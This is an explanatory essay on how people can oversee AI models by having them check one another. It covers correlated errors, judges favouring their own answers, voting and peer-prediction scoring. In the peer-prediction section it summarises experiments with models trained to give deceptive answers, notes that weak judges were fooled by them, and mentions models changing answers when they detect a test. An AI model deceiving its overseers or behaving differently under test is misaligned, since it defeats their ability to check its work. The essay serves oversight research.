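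The researchers had nine models, working without an answer key, mark free-text answers from 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Good models tend to resemble good judges, which explains part of this. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

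This can happen even when judges aren't biased towards related models. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it contradicts the judge's own. This makes it harder to use a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger one.

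Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, machines will become less useful as checks on one another while people become less able to check them. The models in both studies are now old, but newer tests don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but someone would have had to identify which one.

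### Do models favour their own answers?

Developers often have a model check its own work or that of a copy, which adds the risk that the model will favour that work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers written by all eight. Each favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. To distinguish this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge was as likely to choose the replacement, authorship did not explain its original choice. The judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, but some judges still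 favoured their own answers. One Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance of being the better ones, and this fell by 11.9 points for equally inferior answers from another model.

Other results are mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own work more when they recognised it, so removing names may not be enough. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own text beyond a general preference for text by models. It also cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the others. A general preference would be harder to correct, because replacing the judge with another company's model would not remove it.

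### Why the errors coincide

Models share some mistakes because they learned from similar text, but few developers publish their training data, so it is hard to measure how many mistakes are shared for this reason. It is easier to find out which models share a developer or a base architecture. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger of their two leaderboards, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6.

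Models sold by different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought one to check the other would, in effect, have received only one opinion.

Training methods seem to matter too. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In Kohli's experiment, asking models to reason step by step made them less independent, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

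If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, so some shared errors may actually be correct answers. The physicists made a similar mistake when they first marked GPT-6 Astra down for correct calculations. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so bad keys could explain part of the rise in similarity. But they can't explain all the correlation, because Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.28 on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

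### Which differences help?

The obvious remedy is to use models from **different makers**. The table gives the average correlation between the errors of two models.

| Study | Material | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Mixed, mostly easy questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True-or-false claims, read from internal states | 0.36 | 0.26 |

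The differences are all in the right direction, but they are small. Even the largest did little for oversight. The rate at which two models both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs all consisted of models from different makers.

A different model is still better than a second copy. In one of the data sets in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two numerical estimates correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different ones. Errors were not noticeably more correlated between models of the same family than between models of different families. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a different model, and choosing one from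 a different maker seems to add little.

**Different training** has also produced modest results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of model built for judging, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity. These groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make a model err differently without making it worse.

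Machines could also use different information. Gorbett and colleagues tested one version of this by training simple classifiers, called probes, to judge claims from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. The rate at which two models both accepted a false claim fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were just as correlated as those in the models' answers, so the gain came from the probes' greater accuracy.

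Giving the machines separate sources of facts could help more. Suppose the water manager's two machines are each right 95% of the time but rely on the same old map of the pipes, so both are wrong on 3% of questions. She replaces the second with a cruder machine that works from pressure gauges. It is right only 90% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first machine's. When the two agree, they are now right 99.4% of the time instead of 96.9%, and the second machine catches 90% of the first one's errors instead of 40%. Even a second machine that was right only 62% of the time would make agreement as reliable as it was with the original pair, if its errors were independent.

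This works only if the gauges are independent. If the engineers used the old map to decide which pipe each gauge measures, some of the shared errors will return. The better check also takes more work, because the machines now disagree on 14% of questions instead of 4%, and somebody has to settle each disagreement.

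## What can people do when the machines contradict each other?

Lem's controller tosses a coin whenever his machines disagree. He could often do better by first finding out what they disagree about. Suppose the water utility has two machines that propose different night schedules for its valves. The manager can ask each machine to predict the effects of both schedules and rate them. If one machine predicts that a schedule will let dirty water into the hill district and the other predicts that it won't, one of them is wrong, and her next step depends on whether anyone can check in time. If the machines predict the same pressures and savings but rank the schedules differently, they are weighing the utility's goals differently. If they rate both schedules as safe and nearly equal, she loses little by tossing a coin.

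### When somebody can check the answer

If someone can check the answer, the manager doesn't have to decide which machine to trust. Suppose both machines ran the same 400-step pressure calculation and recorded every intermediate result. She compares the two records at step 200, then halfway through whichever part contains a divergence, and so on. After at most nine comparisons, she has found a step where both machines started with the same number but got different results. An engineer can redo that step. Similarly, if two programs are supposed to do the same job, a computer can try inputs until their outputs differ, and a person then only has to work out the right output for that input.

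Mathematics has the most thorough checks. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it using two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is quick to compute, but with the fastest known method for computing the permanent by addition and multiplication, the work keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

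*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic worked independently and published their claimed proofs on the same day. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) counts about 73,000 further lines written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version. A mathematician who distrusts both companies can run the files and get the same result as anyone else.

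Here the two machines agreed. If one of them had instead offered a proof that VP equals VNP, then unless Lean itself had a flaw, the checker would have rejected at least one proof, or the two files would have defined VP or VNP differently. Nobody would have needed to compare the companies' reputations or count how many other models took each side.

People still have to check those definitions, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its title suggests. This is much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for a set of results OpenAI released in August 2026, checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. If a machine gave the manager a formal proof that the pressure stays safe in every pipe on the map, she would likewise have to check the map, because even a flawless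 proof would not cover a pipe missing from it.

A proof checker also settles only whether a proof is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress on it with Levent Alpöge. Both projects used the proof checker Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says it was still unclear what had happened between them, which Lean could not determine.

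### Two machines can raise the alarm, three can vote

Often nobody can check the answer before the manager has to act. If she has two machines and they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, she learns that one is wrong but not which. If she has three and at most one is faulty, she can follow the majority. To outvote m faulty machines, she needs m + 1 sound ones, or 2m + 1 altogether. Voting works only if the sound machines give the same answer. Three sound machines might well produce three different valve schedules, so she would have to put narrower questions to a vote.

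The number rises to 3m + 1 when the machines must agree among themselves, with no trusted person to collect the votes. The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this in 1982 as the *Byzantine generals problem*. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor who tells different people different things. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

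This is impossible with two lieutenants. Suppose the first receives an order to attack, and the second tells him the order was to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack. But the commander may be the traitor and have sent them different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart, so he has to obey the order he received. The second has to obey his for the same reason, so if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

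A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three reports, so they act alike. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have at least two true reports out of three. Tolerating one traitor therefore requires four participants, and tolerating two requires seven. The manager needs fewer machines because she hears from each one directly. AI agents that settle matters in private need the larger number, unless they can sign their messages so that nobody can misquote them.

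### What a close vote is worth

The margin of a vote matters more than the number of voters. Suppose each machine is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 70/30, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. An 8–6 vote leaves a margin of two. If the manager began with no view either way, the odds are now (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the majority is 84.5% likely to be right. A 2–0 vote would be equally strong evidence. By the same rule, if three machines that are each right 90% of the time split 2–1, the majority is 90% likely to be right, the same as a single machine.

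A large panel often looks divided even when it works well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel splits with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits this way on 61% of questions. If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This happens at 14 advisers when each is right 70% of the time and at six when each is right 60% of the time.

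A manager who treated every disagreement between the machines as a failure would throw away many good answers. She can use the size of the majority to judge whether to trust it, but only if she has a fair idea of how accurate the machines are and how often they make the same errors.

### Four computers against one

NASA's Space Shuttle shows that a simple count can be misleading. The craft was too unstable to fly without computers, so four identical machines ran the same software during launch and re-entry. If one disagreed, the other three overruled it. Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* reports that no computer could switch off another. The faulty one triggered warnings, and the crew decided whether to turn it off.

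In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), Garman, who helped run the Shuttle's software division at NASA, explains why the Shuttle had four primary computers. "It takes three to vote", he writes, so the Shuttle needed a fourth to keep voting after one had failed. It also had to be able to return safely after a second failure.

Voting protects against a broken computer but not against an error in software that all four run. NASA therefore had a different company, Rockwell, write a much simpler backup program for a fifth computer. The backup tracked the flight by reading the sensor data that the main computers requested. The astronauts could switch control to the backup but could not switch it back.

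On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, the engineers started the backup computer and it would not synchronise with the four main ones. They first suspected the backup, because it was the odd one out and the main computers had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours. Nobody suspected the main computers until about an hour later, when IBM, which had written their software, began examining the contents of their memory.

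The error had arisen when the engineers switched on the first computer. For synchronisation, it set the starting time for its regular tasks from a list of scheduled tasks instead of a clock. That list should have been empty, but an earlier software change had added an entry, and a later adjustment to a delay created a 1-in-67 chance that the computer would treat its starting time as already past. When this happened, it postponed nearly all its tasks by one cycle, or 40 milliseconds according to Jenkins, and the other three computers copied the timing.

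A few tasks didn't depend on this calculation, so they ran on time. Almost everything else was late, so these tasks appeared to the engineers to be running early. In Garman's words, the correctly timed task "was right and the rest of the world was wrong". The backup was not set to receive data when these tasks ran, so it stopped listening.

Four computers disagreed with the backup, but all four ran the same program and so had the same mistake. In effect, one program disagreed with another, which showed that there was a fault but not where it was. The engineers found it by examining the evidence. The backup was valuable because another company had written its program, but it would have been outvoted if NASA had simply given it a fifth vote.

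NASA could stop the launch because the Shuttle was still on the ground. It restarted the computers that night, confirmed that the timing was right and launched on Sunday. The engineers didn't work out the exact cause until about eight hours after lift-off, but they could launch safely because they had a test for the fault and knew it could not appear during the flight if it was absent at the start. In the air, the crew would have had little time to choose, and their normal rule was to stay with the four main computers.

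### Stopping, trying it out and trusting the record

Stopping is easy to justify when one mistake would do far more harm than the other. Suppose the new valve schedule saves 1,000 a night, while contaminated water in the hill district would cost 2 million. The schedule is worth running only if the chance of contamination is below 1 in 2,000. Now suppose three independent machines, each right 90% of the time, vote 2–1 that it is safe. If the manager initially thought safe and unsafe equally likely, the chance of contamination is still about 1 in 10, so she should keep the old schedule. A majority vote would approve the new one because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

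This works because the old schedule is safe and she can tolerate its leaks for another night. Some decisions have no safe default. In a region short of water, refusing to build a dam may do as much harm as building the wrong one. And if any disagreement halts the work, a single faulty machine can stop it.

The manager may be able to check the machines' claims with a small, reversible trial. She could lower the pressure in a single street for an hour, with a gauge on the pipe and the water shut off from the houses. This would do less harm than a wrong decision, and she would learn something about both machines. Lem's Planetary Coordinator would find this harder, since the worst effects of an economic plan may appear only at full scale or after many years.

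A **track record** helps when some machines are clearly better than others. Suppose a machine that is right 95% of the time disagrees with two that are each right 80% of the time. The first machine's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of its answer. The other two give odds of 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 together if their errors are independent. The first machine's answer is therefore slightly more likely to be right, although it is outnumbered. If the other two were each right 85% of the time, their combined odds would be about 32 to 1, and their answer would be more likely to be right.

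Records like this take a long time to build. Over 100 questions, a machine that is right 95% of the time will make about five mistakes and one that is right 90% of the time will make about ten, but luck alone could easily produce that gap. Several hundred questions would separate them more reliably. Those questions must also resemble the current one, and questions with known answers are usually easier. A machine with an excellent record on ordinary nights could have never been tested on a night when a pump failed.

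### When majorities contradict each other

Voting can produce a contradiction even when each machine's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose the pressure in the hill district will stay safe only if the booster pump is strong enough (p) and has power all night (q). Three machines answer as follows.

| | Strong enough? (p) | Power all night? (q) | Pressure safe? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
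| Machine A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine B | Yes | No | No |
| Machine C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". No machine has made a logical error, but the three majority verdicts are inconsistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The manager can avoid the contradiction by letting the machines vote only on the two premises, which leads to accepting "p and q", or only on the conclusion, which leads to rejecting it.

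The better method depends on which mistake she fears more. Suppose each machine is right about each premise 90% of the time, and all these errors are independent. If the pressure really is safe, voting on the premises gives the right answer 94.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for voting on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is false, voting on the premises gives the wrong answer 2.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore lets through more good schedules, but also slightly more bad ones.

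If the manager had no view beforehand, the votes in the table make each premise 90% likely to be true, and there is an 81% chance that both are. The conclusion is therefore probably right, even though two of the three machines reject it. She should still refuse the schedule, because a 19% chance of dirty water is far too high. Better still, instead of counting votes, she can have an engineer look up the pump's rating and the power supply, which are the two facts the machines disagree about.

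### Rewarding machines for predicting one another

*Peer prediction* is a way to reward truthful answers when nobody has an answer key. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourced work. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps an observer predict what other informed people will say, while a made-up answer usually doesn't.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method to language models. Two models answer a question, and a third, called the expert, estimates how likely the second model's answer was. Suppose the first estimate is 40%. The expert then reads the first model's answer and makes a new estimate. If the estimate rises to 80%, the first model scores log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If it falls to 10%, the score is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39. The models take turns in each role, and the researchers average the scores. The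 expert predicts answers without having to decide which one is right.

The theory shows that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, the possible gain from lying is still small when the group is large and varied enough. These results apply to a model that lies alone, not to a group that colludes.

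In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for scoring had only 135 million weights. Asking a judge with seven billion weights to rate the answers directly worked less well.

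The method resisted deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. A strong expert can often work out the answer itself, so another model's answer does little to improve its predictions. A weak expert relies more on that answer, so a misleading one harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. Direct judging was more easily deceived when the judge was much weaker, and judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

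This makes peer prediction more promising as a way to train models than as a way to settle one dispute. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models they used. Chance alone would give 50%. Using only two machines also creates a mathematical obstacle. If the expert's estimates obey the rules of probability exactly, each machine gets equal credit for helping to predict the other. The difference between their scores must therefore come partly from the expert's limitations.

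The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher-scoring models tended to be less accurate. In one test with four models, deception became advantageous once two of them were deceptive. A smaller expert did better in a similar test, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

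Some versions of peer prediction don't need an expert. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores two models by how their answers line up over many questions. Suppose both say yes on 45% of the questions, both say no on 45%, and they disagree on the other 10%, with each model saying yes on half of those. The score depends on the square of the determinant of these four shares, which is 0.45 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2. If one model always said yes, the determinant would be zero, so a model can't earn a good score by giving the popular answer every time. But if one model reversed all its answers, the determinant would be −0.2, and its square, and so the reward, would be the same as before. Someone would still need to know at least a few of the correct answers to tell a perfectly honest model from a perfectly dishonest one.

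No version can find a mistake that all the machines have learned as fact. If they learned from the same outdated map, their answers will predict one another very well even where the map is wrong.

### When the machines weigh goals differently

No vote or test can settle how bad it is to make someone leave home. Both machines predicted that the dam would save 100 million a year and force 5,000 people to move. They disagreed about the dam because one put the cost of each forced move at 15,000 a year and the other at 25,000.

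The board can make this disagreement much smaller by dividing the dam's benefit by the number of people who would have to move. This gives 20,000 a year per person, so the dam is worth building only if a forced move costs each person less than that. The board needs to decide only whether the loss is worse than 20,000 a year, and it can ask the public and those who would have to move. It doesn't need the exact price of losing a home, or Lem's impossible list of prices for every conflict of interests.

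The board may not know what weights the machines have used, especially if the machines are black boxes, but it can estimate them by varying the question. Suppose it asks each machine about dams that save the same amount but displace different numbers of people. The first machine will support the dam until the number reaches about 6,667, which implies a weight of 15,000 per person. The second will stop supporting it at 4,000, which implies 25,000. This works if each machine applies its weights consistently and doesn't change its answers because it detects a test. It also gets harder with more goals. If the dam affected a wetland and a fishery too, the board would have to vary each effect separately and look for interactions between them.

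People may be tempted to skip this work and pick the machine whose recommendation they like. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers, then chose advisers for new tasks. They came to prefer advisers whose recommendations had matched their own values. They were also more likely to refuse AI help when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise them.

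Choosing an adviser with similar values is reasonable when the dispute is only about values. But a board member who wants the dam may also prefer the machine with the more favourable rainfall forecast. The board can guard against this by settling the facts first and choosing its weights before it learns which plan those weights would support. If its members still disagree, they need an ordinary political procedure, such as a vote among people who are answerable for the result.

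### When both plans are good

Suppose both machines agree that one schedule would save 3.1 million litres a night and the other 3.0 million, and that both are safe. If the manager tosses a coin, she loses 50,000 litres a night on average compared with choosing the better schedule. If she keeps the old schedule for another week while she studies the question, she loses about 21 million litres, which would take more than a year to recover at 50,000 litres a night.

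She should adopt one schedule in full. Each might keep the hill district safe by raising the pressure in a different main, and a mixture could leave out both increases. Even choosing by coin toss would be better than combining them, because somebody has examined each schedule but not the mixture.

### How products present disagreement

Several companies now sell tools that give the same question to rival models. The tools differ mainly in how much of the models' disagreement they show the user.

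Microsoft offers a mode called Model Council in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes reports. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude answer the user's question separately. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds. A third model writes the summary, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*. If the summary leaves something out, the user can check the reports.

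Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that the default mode is Critique, so users have to select Model Council themselves. In Critique, GPT drafts a report and Claude then works on its structure, completeness and citations, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. This is convenient for someone who wants one finished report, but it is closer to editing than to opposition. Berry's *Dual‑Model Researcher* (2026) concludes that the new modes may make first drafts more reliable but that people still need to review the results.

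Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, launched Model Council in February 2026. Claude, GPT and Google's Gemini each answer a user's question, and a fourth model combines their answers, according to Thomson Reuters. CIOL adds that this model resolves conflicts where it can and marks the rest. For the conflicts it resolves, the user has to trust a single model's judgment about which answer was right.

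A tool from the United Nations University reviews a research paper twice, for example with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a script looks for discrepancies between the scores. A separate AI judge then reads the paper and both reviews and issues a tie-breaking verdict. This is better than adding a third vote, because the judge can check the reviews against the paper. But nobody has checked the judge, and it may share the reviewers' errors if it comes from the same model family.

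OneAnswerAI, a mobile app, goes furthest towards hiding disagreement. It can combine answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models into one. Foroudian writes in *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* that the app flags disagreements but accepts only information that the consensus supports. This should remove many invented facts, but it would also remove a true warning that only one model gave. If the app judges each claim separately, it could also accept two claims and reject the statement that both are true.

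An Anthropic experiment suggests how serious the loss of a lone warning could be. In *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence available to all four pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most families of models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much better, at about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so a user would have done better to ask the four agents for their evidence than for their votes.

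People who are shown a disagreement may not use it well. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Simple AI models, each right 70% of the time, then gave their own predictions with short explanations, and people could change their answers. On two of the three tasks, people with three AI advisers did better than people with one. People with five did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

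Dissent among the advisers made people more likely to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all the advisers disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. People whose first answer was wrong switched 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but 46% of the time when only two were.

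With five advisers, a 4–1 vote helped people on all three tasks, but a 3–2 vote did not help significantly on any of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. Part of the reason may be that a 3–2 vote gives no more evidence than one adviser's answer, even when the advisers' errors are independent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a different display. An AI combined a verdict based on an image with one based on a list of attributes to give advice, and some participants could see both verdicts. Seeing them improved people's use of the advice by 3.8 percentage points when the verdicts agreed but did not help when they conflicted, which is when the researchers had expected it to help most. The advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so a conflict gave people no reason to trust it less. To benefit from seeing a conflict, they would have needed to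 know what it was about and have some way to look into it.
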